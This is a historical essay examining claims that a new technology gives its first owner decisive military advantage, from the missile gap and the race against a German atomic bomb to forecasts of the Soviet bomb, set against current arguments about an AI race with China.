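# Claims that a new technology will give its first owner decisive military advantage, from the atomic bomb to the AI race

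## What a claim of decisive advantage says and how it can be checked

A state has a decisive advantage when its military lead is large enough to let it defeat or coerce a major rival with acceptable losses. Since 1939, American scientists, officials and politicians have repeatedly predicted that a new technology would give its first owner such an advantage, or warned that a rival was ahead in that technology. They have made these claims about the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb, bombers, missiles, computers and, now, artificial intelligence (AI).

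On 18 October 1960, three weeks before he was elected president, Senator John F. Kennedy addressed the American Legion, a veterans' organisation. In the text his campaign released beforehand, *Excerpts of Speech by Senator John F. Kennedy, American Legion Convention* (1960), he warned that the Soviet Union would soon be "outproducing us two or three to one in the field of missiles", and that a Soviet surprise attack might then destroy the forces the United States meant to retaliate with. He called the coming years "the period of the missile gap". In the speech he gave, *Speech of Senator John F. Kennedy, American Legion Convention, Miami Beach, FL* (1960), he left out that phrase but kept the ratio, which he credited to the Eisenhower administration's own testimony to the Senate.

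In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He added that China had a clear path to competing for superintelligence.

### Advantage claims and gap claims

Kennedy and Aschenbrenner each made an advantage claim, that the first owner of a technology will gain decisive advantage, and a gap claim, that a rival is ahead, or soon will be, in a technology that matters for war. Kennedy's ratio of two or three to one was a gap claim, while his warning about surprise attack was about what the extra missiles would let their owner do. Aschenbrenner argued for the two claims under separate headings. He supported the advantage claim with the Gulf War of 1991, in which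 a coalition with better technology destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. To argue that China could compete, he cited chip factories, electricity supply and the theft of American algorithms. Each claim has to be checked on its own evidence, since chip factories have no bearing on whether the Gulf War is a good guide.

The two kinds of claim therefore need different evidence. A gap claim is about quantities and dates. The National Park Service defines the missile gap as the difference between the number of missiles Americans believed the Soviets had and the number the United States had. The Soviet figure was an estimate, so any error in it made the gap wrong by the same amount. Counting missiles can't settle an advantage claim, which depends on how a weapon performs against a rival's forces and how the rival's government behaves when threatened.

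Either claim can be true while the other is false. A rival may lead in a technology that isn't decisive. Aschenbrenner himself put stealth aircraft and hypersonic missiles in this class, because a country that falls behind in one of them can make up for it elsewhere. Or a technology could bring dominance when no rival is close to having it. Sceptics usually attack only one of the claims. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argued that American fears rest on a misreading of China's capabilities. This is an objection to a gap claim, and it gives no reason to doubt that superintelligence would bring dominance to whoever built it.

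Writers also differ on how large the promised advantage is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead that would permit "complete world domination", a definition that *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes. Most of the Cold War claims require only a smaller advantage, enough to beat or coerce one major rival with acceptable losses.

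### Why a gap frightens people only if they grant the advantage

Kennedy joked to the Legionnaires that it was no use wagging a finger at the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to tell him that the Soviets led in rockets and the Americans in colour television. He said he would take his television in black and white. Nobody in the hall worried about a gap in televisions, because they did not think televisions would decide a war.

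Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out the same logic for AI. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They conclude that the United States must build it first because letting a rival do so would be intolerable. This conclusion depends on the assumption of decisive advantage. If AI improved military power only gradually, a state that was somewhat behind could keep rough parity through its own development and could tolerate being second.

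The assumption also changes how much spending seems sensible. In March 1960, Kennedy said in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at Luncheon Meeting, Mauston, Wisconsin* that his extra defence measures would cost less than one per cent of gross national product. That is cheap if the gap endangers the country's survival, but much harder to defend if the other side's additional missiles would leave America's ability to retaliate intact. Gaps can matter for smaller reasons, such as prestige or exports, but those would hardly justify a crash programme, meaning a development effort given priority over almost everything else so that it finishes as early as possible.

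Political arguments often imply a decisive advantage without stating it. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the accompanying letter warned of China's growing capabilities and of the risk that America would fall behind. Only the words "win" and "war" implied that the leader would gain a decisive advantage.

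### Four predictions

Together the two claims amount to a forecast that a race is under way and that its winner will dominate the loser. For that to come true, four things have to happen:

1. The rival is really trying to build the technology.
2. The lead, whoever holds it, will last.
3. While it lasts, the leader will have enough working weapons and the means to deliver them.
4. The other side will then yield or lose.

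Whether a rival is trying to build the technology depends on its leaders' decisions as much as its abilities. A country may have the physicists, ore and factories for a bomb but no bomb programme, because its leaders prefer to spend the money on tanks. Signs of a real effort include budgets, the movement of specialists and purchases of unusual materials. The best evidence is a record of the order to go ahead, but outsiders seldom see one until archives open. Some forecasts concern an effort that has not yet begun, and predicting a foreign government's future decision is harder than detecting an existing laboratory. In 2024, for example, Aschenbrenner expected China to make an extraordinary effort once its leaders understood what was at stake.

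A prediction that a lead will last can be proved wrong only if it specifies how long. The lead time is the interval between one state's success with a technology and the next state's. A state has a monopoly on a weapon while it is the only one with a working version. Kennedy (1958), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, named 1960 to 1964 as the most critical years of the missile gap, which left him open to correction. Not all forecasters are this specific. When Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China in AI would be far enough, none had a clear answer.

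A successful test does not by itself provide a usable force. The weapon's owner still has to manufacture it in quantity, build aircraft or rockets to carry it, find bases within range, train crews and locate targets. Kennedy complained in 1958 that American bombers would need two to four refuellings to reach Soviet territory, and that the Air Force had too few tankers to provide them. Software has a similar problem. A specialist quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* doubted that a three-month lead in AI models would count for much against a rival that was quicker to put its models to military use.

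This prediction and the one about the length of the lead have to come true together. The leader can exploit its advantage only from the time it has enough usable weapons until the rival can hit back in kind. Suppose the rival needs four years to reach that point. A leader that takes one year to build its force then has three years to exploit it, while a leader that takes five has none, even though both were first by the same margin.

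The last prediction, that the other side will yield or lose, depends least on engineering. It depends on what other forces the rival has, how much damage its government will accept, and whether the leading country is willing to use the weapon or can convince others that it is. Yielding and losing are separate outcomes, since a government may refuse every demand and then lose the war, or yield without fighting.

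### Why one failure is enough

The forecast fails if any one of its four predictions is wrong. If the lead ends before the weapons are ready, it never becomes a threat. Even plentiful weapons are not decisive if the other side will not give in and the leader cannot defeat it without unacceptable losses. If the rival is not trying to build the weapon, the claim of advantage may still be true, since the weapon could do everything its advocates hope. But there is no race to lose and no danger in taking more time.

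A chain of four predictions like this is less likely to be right than it seems. If each prediction has an 80 per cent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are right is about 41 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is still only about 66 per cent.

People can be right about one link and wrong about another, because the links require different knowledge. A physicist may forecast the date of a rival's first test to within a year but have no special knowledge of whether that rival's leaders would back down in a crisis. An air force general may understand bomber ranges well and still misjudge what foreign factories are making. Historical forecasts that are judged simply "right" or "wrong" were usually right about some links and wrong about others.

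Two things make these claims harder to check. First, a government may act on a warning. If it is told of a coming missile gap, builds more missiles and so never falls behind, the person who warned it may still have been right. The fairer test is to compare the warning with what the rival had and was doing at the time. Second, the country in the lead may never try to exploit its advantage. Then nobody learns for certain whether the other side would have yielded, and historians have to argue from how both governments behaved in crises.

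### Terms from nuclear strategy

A first strike is an attack that aims to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. Kennedy feared one in 1960 because, by his account, more than 90 per cent of America's retaliatory capacity was at fixed, unprotected bases whose locations the Soviets knew.

A state has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear forces would survive a first strike to retaliate. Missile submarines are the usual example, because they are hard to find and therefore hard to destroy. Kennedy wanted Polaris submarines and land-based Minuteman missiles as "an invulnerable retaliatory force".

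Deterrence means using a threat to stop a rival from doing something, and it can work for the weaker side. For example, Katzke and Futerman say that the United States might win an all-out war with China but is unwilling to risk the destruction of a major American city.

In 1958 Kennedy tried to express the conditions for deterrence as a comparison of two sums, which he called the "deterrent ratio". On one side he put Soviet striking power, Soviet defences and the vulnerability of America's retaliatory forces. On the other he put the size of those forces, American defences and the Soviet Union's own vulnerability to damage. Deterrence would hold so long as the Soviet total was no greater than the American one. He gave no common unit for adding things as different as radar lines and bombers, and admitted that the formula was somewhat oversimplified. Even so, it shows why a ratio of missiles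 alone cannot establish a claim of advantage, since the missile count enters directly into only two of the six terms.

Compellence is the use of a threat to make a rival do something or undo what it has already done. In October 1962, for example, the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. The economist Thomas Schelling, who coined the word, thought compellence was generally harder than deterrence because a government that complies must visibly give way. An owner of a new weapon that hopes to dominate without fighting must be able to compel its rivals, and success at deterring them does not prove that it can.

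A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the agreed written judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question, with dissents in footnotes. On the missile gap, for example, the Army and the Navy both disagreed with the prevailing view, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*. Many Estimates are now public, so historians can compare what officials expected with what the Soviet Union actually had.

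### The cases in order, 1939 to 1991

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The United States began its own bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, in 1942, tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. Its monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. President Harry Truman decided in January 1950 to pursue the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The United States exploded its first full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in November 1955. Talk of a bomber gap began in the mid-1950s. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead between continents, and launched the satellite Sputnik. The argument over a missile gap ran from then until 1961.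 Between 1961 and 1966 some American officials worried about Soviet cybernetics, the science of control and communication in machines and living things. In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles with several separately aimed warheads. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s, and by the end of that decade critics were warning of a "window of vulnerability" in which a Soviet attack could destroy America's land-based missiles. Japan started its Fifth Generation computer project in 1982. The following year the United States began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a military programme for AI and advanced computers, and President Ronald Reagan announced research on missile defence. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991.

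## The race against a German atomic bomb, and the bomb's use against Japan

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element roughly half as heavy. They had split the uranium nucleus. Each split, or fission, releases energy and more neutrons. If those neutrons split other nuclei, they start a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and now worked in New York, feared that Germany would build the bomb first. In the summer of 1939 he drafted a letter to Roosevelt and persuaded his old friend Einstein to sign it.

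### From Einstein's letter to a crash programme

The letter was more cautious than its reputation suggests. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) thought a chain reaction almost certain in the near future but a bomb "much less certain". He wrote that one bomb carried by boat might destroy a port, but that it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He asked for a trusted go-between with the physicists, a supply of uranium ore and some extra research money. He gave two facts about Germany, neither of which showed that it was building a bomb. It had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments.

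Roosevelt received the letter in mid-October 1939 and set up a committee. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), he believed that the United States could not risk letting Hitler be the only one with atomic bombs. But the first grant was only $6,000, for uranium oxide, and by November 1941 the government had spent only about $300,000 on fission, according to a later estimate by General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, cited in Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013).

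In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a short memorandum explaining how fast neutrons would make a lump of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare isotope that splits most easily, explode as a bomb. A British committee, code-named MAUD, studied the idea and in mid-1941 judged a bomb feasible. Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research for Roosevelt, brought the president the British findings on 9 October 1941.

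Accounts differ on what Roosevelt approved that day. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, he authorised only research and development, and Bush had to come back to him before starting production. The physicist Cameron Reed notes that the official historians, Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, place the fundamental decision at this meeting. Roosevelt sent Bush a handwritten "OK" on 19 January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, and late that year, in December, he approved $500 million. Each step made the next easier, and *The Manhattan Project* treats the December decision as inevitable by the time he made it.

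An early estimate put the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By 1946 it had cost $2.2 billion (Stine 2009, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*). In its peak year the project took 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product and 1 per cent of federal spending.

### What the fear rested on

By the summer of 1942, American scientists commonly estimated that Germany was six months to three years ahead. Houghton calls their fear reasonable and collects considerable evidence for it. American scientists who came home from Europe in 1939 described a large group in Berlin working to separate uranium isotopes. That June, the physicist Siegfried Flügge discussed nuclear energy in a German journal that anyone could buy. Peter Debye, who had lost control of his Berlin physics institute, arrived in the United States in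 January 1940 and reported that practically every German expert on atomic physics was passing through the institute.

Germany also had the means. It held the Joachimsthal uranium mine and probably a large stock of Congolese ore captured in Belgium. It also controlled a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which slows neutrons and so helps a reactor run. Many of the Manhattan Project's leading physicists had trained in Germany and knew how good their former teachers were. They worried most about Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate at 32. He had turned down several university posts during a tour of the United States in 1939, and his hosts concluded that he was going home to serve his country.

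Almost all of this was evidence of Germany's ability to build a bomb. The best evidence of its progress was poor. In 1941 Szilárd heard from a friend, who had heard it from a traveller from Switzerland, that the Germans had achieved a chain reaction. The report was false, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first one in December 1942. With no better evidence, the Americans estimated German progress from their own. Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory, told Bush in June 1942 that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping fission bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. Compton had no intelligence reports to support this date, and it helped his case for speeding up his own programme.

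American intelligence made no major effort to look for a Japanese bomb, which shows how much weight officials gave to a country's ability to build one. According to Houghton, they thought Japan lacked the ore, the industry and enough qualified physicists, and they had seen no sign that it was interested.

### What Germany did

The German army set up a uranium programme in September 1939. By 1941 Heisenberg had concluded that a bomb was possible in principle but many years away, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016). Until then the army had little reason to press him, because Germany was winning the war with ordinary weapons.

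That changed in the winter of 1941–42, when the Soviet army counterattacked and the United States entered the war. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the programme, describes what followed in PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*. For the first time, Army Ordnance, the weapons development office, asked the scientists when it could expect nuclear weapons. They answered that a bomb could be built, but not soon and only with great resources. Army Ordnance kept the research at laboratory scale rather than move to industrial production.

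Other accounts date the decision later and attribute it to more senior figures. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says Hitler himself decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Heisenberg met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that month. According to HistoryNet, Heisenberg said that just developing the large cyclotrons (particle accelerators) needed to extract uranium-235 would take at least two years. Speer offered to build them, but Heisenberg replied that German physicists would first have to practise on a small one. Speer then gave up on a major programme. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* treats the meeting as confirming a choice already made, which fits Walker's dates. On either account, Germany had turned away from a weapons programme by the summer of 1942, just as the United States was committing itself to one.

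Historians most often explain the decision by the time a bomb would have taken. Speer and the physicists expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany was also short of materials and workers, which its armaments factories needed. But shortages alone can't explain the decision, because Germany paid for one enormous weapons project, the V-2 rocket. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) estimate that Germany spent 10 million marks on uranium and 2 billion on the V-2, which they judge weighed on the German economy about as heavily as $2 billion did on the American one.

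The state of German physics is in sharper dispute. Popp and his co-authors argue that Germany never started a bomb programme, rather than starting one that failed. Nobody in Germany wrote an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so officials had no detailed proposal to consider. A long army report of February 1942 praised plutonium, an artificial element made in reactors, as an explosive, but its technical chapters left out the fission of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, the process on which a uranium bomb depends. Walker has argued that in mid-1942 nobody in Britain or America fully understood the bomb either. Reed (2025) rejects this in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, because British and American reports of 1940 and 1941 had already dealt with critical mass, yield and premature detonation.

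After the war Heisenberg said that he and his colleagues had deliberately misled the regime. Few historians now accept this. British officers secretly recorded ten captured German scientists at Farm Hall, a house in England, as they heard the news of Hiroshima. Reed says the story that the scientists had refused on principle began in those conversations. Walker believes they did not hold back their research, but for the most part did not push as hard as they could have.

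Popp and colleagues argue that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb even if it had tried, since the American enrichment plants alone cost $1.2 billion. They think a few plutonium bombs were barely conceivable by 1944, but only if Germany had begun an all-out effort by about the middle of 1940, when it had just beaten France and saw no need for such an effort. Germany made less than 14 tonnes of uranium metal during the whole war, while a single American pilot reactor held about 100 tonnes.

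### Finding out, and carrying on

The first good evidence on whether Germany was racing to build a bomb came from its physics journals. Early in the war, Peierls found that the scientists a bomb project would need were still publishing on other subjects, and he inferred that Germany had no crash programme. By the end of 1943 British intelligence agreed. It had kept track of Heisenberg with little trouble and had seen no sign of large factories.

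Groves would not rely on an absence of evidence. In January 1944 he told the British that he could not dismiss the possibility of a German bomb until someone explained the reports of ample ore and the Germans' early interest. That March, Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, read a German paper that implied great ignorance and warned that the ignorance might be feigned. This caution was sensible, but it made the claim very hard to disprove, since both silence and harmless publications could be part of a deception.

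Alsos, an American mission of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies across Europe, settled the matter. In November 1944 it captured documents in Strasbourg, and its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was far behind even in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit later stressing that this was eight months before the first American test. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the Allies had rounded up Germany's uranium and its scientists in the spring of 1945.

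Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team who had joined to deter Hitler, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos when the German danger faded. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat left before Christmas that year. His colleagues were by then racing to finish the bomb, and CERN Courier calls it remarkable how few of them asked whether they should. Rotblat published his account only in 1985, and Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that the familiar story of a purely ethical resignation is too simple.

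In July 1945, Szilárd and 69 other scientists signed a petition to President Truman. They wrote that they had worked on the bomb because they feared Germany would build one, and that this danger had passed. They asked Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They also warned that American cities, too, would be in continuous danger if rival powers came to hold such weapons without control. The petition apparently never reached Truman.

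### Was the race a mistake?

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, argued in 2022 that these scientists had been racing against nobody. He thinks that without their lobbying and work, the United States would not have attempted a crash programme when it did, and that in peacetime it would have struggled to justify spending 0.4 per cent of national income on one. He suggests that the race may have brought nuclear weapons forward by as much as a decade. Soviet spies also stole information from the programme, which helped the Soviet Union to test its own bomb in 1949. If the weapon had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, Belfield thinks, the powers might have had a better chance of agreeing to control it.

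Some participants came to share his regret. According to *Between Pacifism and Nuclear Energy (1930-1955)* (2007), Einstein said several times that he would not have lifted a finger if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

The usual reply is that nobody could have known in time. Belfield largely accepts this, and the Bulletin article, which makes the same case as his, also says the scientists were "surely right" to push for the bomb in 1942 given what they knew. Building a bomb that proved unnecessary would waste money and hasten an arms race, but failing to build one might leave Hitler with the only bombs in the world, which would be far worse. Even a modest chance of that could justify a large effort to guard against it.

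That defence is strong for 1939 to 1942 and gets weaker with each later year. Peierls's survey shows that a careful reader could learn a good deal from published sources, and by the end of 1944 the Americans had the Strasbourg papers. The German threat can easily justify starting the project, but continuing it was a separate decision that is harder to justify on the same grounds.

Belfield's account of the error is better supported than his account of its consequences, because fear of Germany was not the only motive for building the bomb. By 1942 the MAUD report had also convinced American leaders that a bomb could make a real difference to the war they were fighting. They might have gone ahead for that reason even if they had known exactly what Heisenberg's laboratory was doing. A delay of ten years is therefore a guess, although some delay seems likely if the refugee physicists had never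 raised the alarm.

### Why Japan surrendered

The United States is the only state that has used a nuclear monopoly in war. On 26 July 1945 the Allies called on Japan to surrender unconditionally. An American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August and invaded Japanese-held Manchuria hours later. On 9 August the Americans dropped a second atomic bomb, on Nagasaki. Japan offered to surrender the next day if it could keep its emperor, and accepted the Allied terms on 14 August. By the end of the year the two bombs had killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people.

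Historians such as Sadao Asada and Richard Frank give the bombs the main credit for Japan's surrender. Their best evidence is that on 8 August, before the Soviet attack, Emperor Hirohito told his foreign minister that Japan could not go on fighting against such a weapon and should end the war quickly. The bomb also undermined the army's strategy of making an invasion so bloody that the Americans would offer better terms, because an enemy able to destroy Japan from the air might never need to land. In his broadcast to the nation on 15 August, Hirohito spoke of a new and cruel bomb and did not mention the Soviet attack.

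In his 2005 book *Racing the Enemy*, Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues that the Soviet attack mattered more than the bomb. Japan's leaders had spent the summer hoping that Stalin would broker a compromise peace, and the invasion ended that hope. American bombers had already burned more than sixty Japanese cities without forcing a surrender, so losing another was not obviously a turning point. The six-man Supreme War Council did not meet to discuss surrender until the morning of 9 August, just over three days after Hiroshima but only hours after the Soviet attack. When Hirohito addressed his soldiers on 17 August, he gave Soviet entry into the war as a reason for laying down their arms and did not mention the bomb.

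The emperor's two statements prove little, because he fitted each to its audience. Civilians had endured the bombing, and many of the soldiers were facing the Soviet army. The timing of the council is ambiguous too, because the foreign minister had asked for a meeting on 8 August, the day before the invasion. The council's split on 9 August is better evidence. Its members knew of the invasion and both bombs, yet they still divided three to three over whether to demand more than the emperor's survival, and Hirohito had to break the tie. If both shocks together barely moved the military leaders, it is hard to be sure that either alone would have been enough. The US Strategic Bombing Survey went further in 1946 and judged that Japan would probably have surrendered by 1 November without either, though critics say the survey's own interviews with Japanese leaders do not support this. The bombs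 and the invasion probably acted together to make a government that was already losing the war surrender, but the first bomb came only three days before the invasion, so no one can separate their effects with confidence.

Even if the atomic bomb forced Japan to surrender, that is weak evidence of what a nuclear monopoly could achieve against an equally powerful rival. By August 1945 Japan had lost most of its navy, an American blockade was cutting off its food and oil, and Germany, its last major ally, had surrendered in May. Japan could not strike back at American cities. The United States was also already waging total war on Japan, whereas using the bomb against a rival at peace would have meant starting a war.

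The American stockpile was also tiny. Popp and colleagues count four bombs produced by that August, including the one tested in New Mexico, and Groves expected about a dozen by the end of the year. Japan's leaders could not have known this. On 9 August the army minister passed on a captured American airman's story that the United States had a hundred more. The Soviet Union, which had spies inside the Manhattan Project, would have been much harder to bluff.

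## How long the American atomic monopoly was expected to last

The American atomic monopoly lasted just over four years, from the test of 16 July 1945 to the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. American officials' decisions about how fast to demobilise and what to offer in negotiations depended on how long they thought it would last. Most of them got the date badly wrong, even though they had only one rival to watch and already knew how the weapon worked.

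### The forecasts

The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, collected most of the forecasts below. Houghton adds those of the chemist Irving Langmuir and of the Franck committee, a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago that included Szilárd. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, supplies most of the official American and British ones. The last column gives the error to the nearest year, with a plus sign if the Soviet bomb came sooner than forecast and a minus sign if it came later.

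| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Predicted date | Error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck committee | June 1945 | 1948–49 | −1 to 0 |
| Groves | 28 September 1945 | 1952–55, at a peacetime pace | +3 to +6 |
| Groves | 9 October 1945 | 1950–65 | +1 to +16 |
| Szilárd | 18 October 1945 | 1951 | +2 |
| Langmuir | November 1945 | 1948 | −1 |
| Groves | 29 November 1945 | 1960–65, if the work was secret | +11 to +16 |
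| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | 10 December 1945 | 1947 | −2 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | +2 |
| CIA's predecessor | October 1946 | 1950–53 | 0 to +4 |
| Oppenheimer | April 1948 | Not "for a long time to come" | No date given |
| Compton | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 | +3 to +20 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 | +4 |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 | +1 |
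| CIA | 24 August 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 | +4 |

Groves gave three different ranges in about two months, partly because he was answering different questions. In October he said the time would depend on how far the other country went all out and "threw security to the winds", while in November he assumed complete secrecy. When senators heard that his figure might be wrong, he replied that it might be too low, and that the Soviets might need forty or fifty years. President Truman thought the Soviets would never build a bomb, according to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*.

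Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to give longer forecasts, and that the shorter forecasts came closer to the truth. Groves, who knew more than anyone about how the Americans had made the bomb, gave one of the least accurate forecasts.

The finding about access has important exceptions. The members of the Franck committee were insiders, and so were the 300 Los Alamos scientists who warned in September 1945 that another country could have the bomb "within a few years". Many of them wanted international control of atomic energy, and the prospect of a short monopoly supported their case. But they also had good evidence, because they had worked alongside Soviet physicists in Europe before the war and knew how able those physicists were. They disagreed with Groves mainly about which part of the job was hard, since he thought the physics was easy and the factories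 were the real secret.

### Why Groves expected a long monopoly

Groves had asked the companies that built his factories. In May 1945 an official at the chemical company DuPont told him that Soviet mechanics at a Moscow ammonia plant had let their machines pound until they broke. On 1 June the vice president of Union Carbide said that without American knowledge the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium. DuPont's president thought they could copy the plutonium works at Hanford in four or five years if they had the basic plans. His estimate was more useful because the first Soviet bomb used plutonium. The Soviets had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Groves nevertheless told magazine readers in 1948 that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb within a decade even with complete American blueprints.

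He also had a secret reason for confidence. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up uranium, and by Gordin's account it came to control 97 per cent of the world's known supply, most of it in the Belgian Congo. Few outsiders knew this, which helps explain why they expected a shorter monopoly.

Nobody had looked very hard for uranium before the war, when it was used mainly as a yellow pigment. Once governments began prospecting, they found that it was fairly plentiful. The Soviet Union could also use poor ore, sometimes containing only 1 or 2 per cent uranium, though refining it took longer.

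Groves was right, though, that a shortage of uranium would slow the Soviets down. The historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get its uranium. Soviet scientists had found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the programme, estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, in the Soviet zone of Germany.

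Gordin thinks Groves's main mistake was to ask what the Soviet economy could do in normal circumstances. After Hiroshima, Stalin told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like." The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked the west of the country, yet by 1951 the bomb project employed more than 600,000 people, including about 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe. The New York Review of Books notes that prisoners also dug ore in Central Asia. Stalin could also strip factories from occupied Europe and let civilians go without. Gordin argues that Groves identified the obstacles correctly, but that the physicists' forecast was closer because Stalin could use terror to speed up every part of the project except the physics.

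Many Americans took Germany's failure to build a bomb as evidence that dictatorship hindered science. Vannevar Bush argued in a 1949 book that a regime like Stalin's was badly suited to pioneering science because it punished independent thought. The Soviet regime had driven out its best geneticists, which gave his argument some support. But to build an atomic bomb, the Soviets only had to repeat what the Americans had already shown to be possible, and a dictatorship that could direct labour and materials at will was well suited to that.

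### Secrecy, interests and "five years"

Secrecy prevented anyone from putting the evidence together. American agencies could not freely share what they knew about their own bomb, and they had no agents inside the Soviet Union. Soviet statements did not help either. In November 1947 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, was bluffing when he said that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret".

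The armed services also had an interest in when the first Soviet bomb was expected. Gordin says the Air Force, which would deliver atomic bombs, favoured an early date, while the Navy favoured a late one, perhaps because it feared the new weapon would make ships obsolete. According to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), the Air Force was the only institution to get the date right. But in the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), Air Force intelligence endorsed mid-1953 as the most probable date, so at best the Air Force held two views.

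Forecasters seldom defined "having the bomb". They might have meant a working reactor, a first test, a sizeable stockpile or a force able to strike American cities, and these could be years apart. This vagueness let people agree on "five years" for different reasons, and their agreement made the number look more reliable than it was.

Forecasts kept placing the first Soviet bomb about five years away, even as time passed. In 1946 Bethe and Seitz estimated five years, which meant 1951. The official forecast that October was 1950 to 1953, and the middle of that range was also about five years away. In July 1948, nearly two years later, the CIA's most probable date was mid-1953, again five years away.

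After the Soviet test, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, took advantage of a similar ambiguity. He told a congressional committee in October 1949 that his agency had made an "error of a few months" (Burr 2009), counting from mid-1950, which the CIA had given as the earliest possible date. The committee's chairman then read out the most probable date, mid-1953, which the CIA had repeated as late as 20 September, three weeks after the test.

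### What the CIA later concluded

Steury, a historian on the CIA's staff, found that the agency's forecasts of the first Soviet bomb became "more precise but less accurate" between 1946 and 1949, as analysts narrowed a range of 1950 to 1953 down to its later end. The analysts had little direct evidence, so they used the American project as a template, without allowing for stolen secrets, captured German scientists or the great advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

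The analysts also trusted pre-war surveys of Soviet uranium too much. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tonnes a month to the Soviet Union, enough to produce as much as 60 tonnes of uranium metal a month. The whole United States made only 3 to 5 tonnes of calcium a year. The analysts calculated that the shipments implied two large plutonium reactors, but they dismissed this conclusion because they estimated that the Soviets had too little ore for such a project.

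In June 1947 they concluded instead that the Soviets had at most a small experimental reactor, like the one Fermi's team had started in December 1942. The Americans had tested a bomb 31 months after starting that reactor, so at the same pace the Soviets could not have one before January 1950. Kurchatov had actually started his first reactor in December 1946. Had the analysts known this, the same calculation would have given July 1949, a month before the actual test. The American timetable was therefore a better guide than Steury allows. The analysts assumed too late a starting date, and then added more time because they expected uranium shortages and export controls to slow the Soviets.

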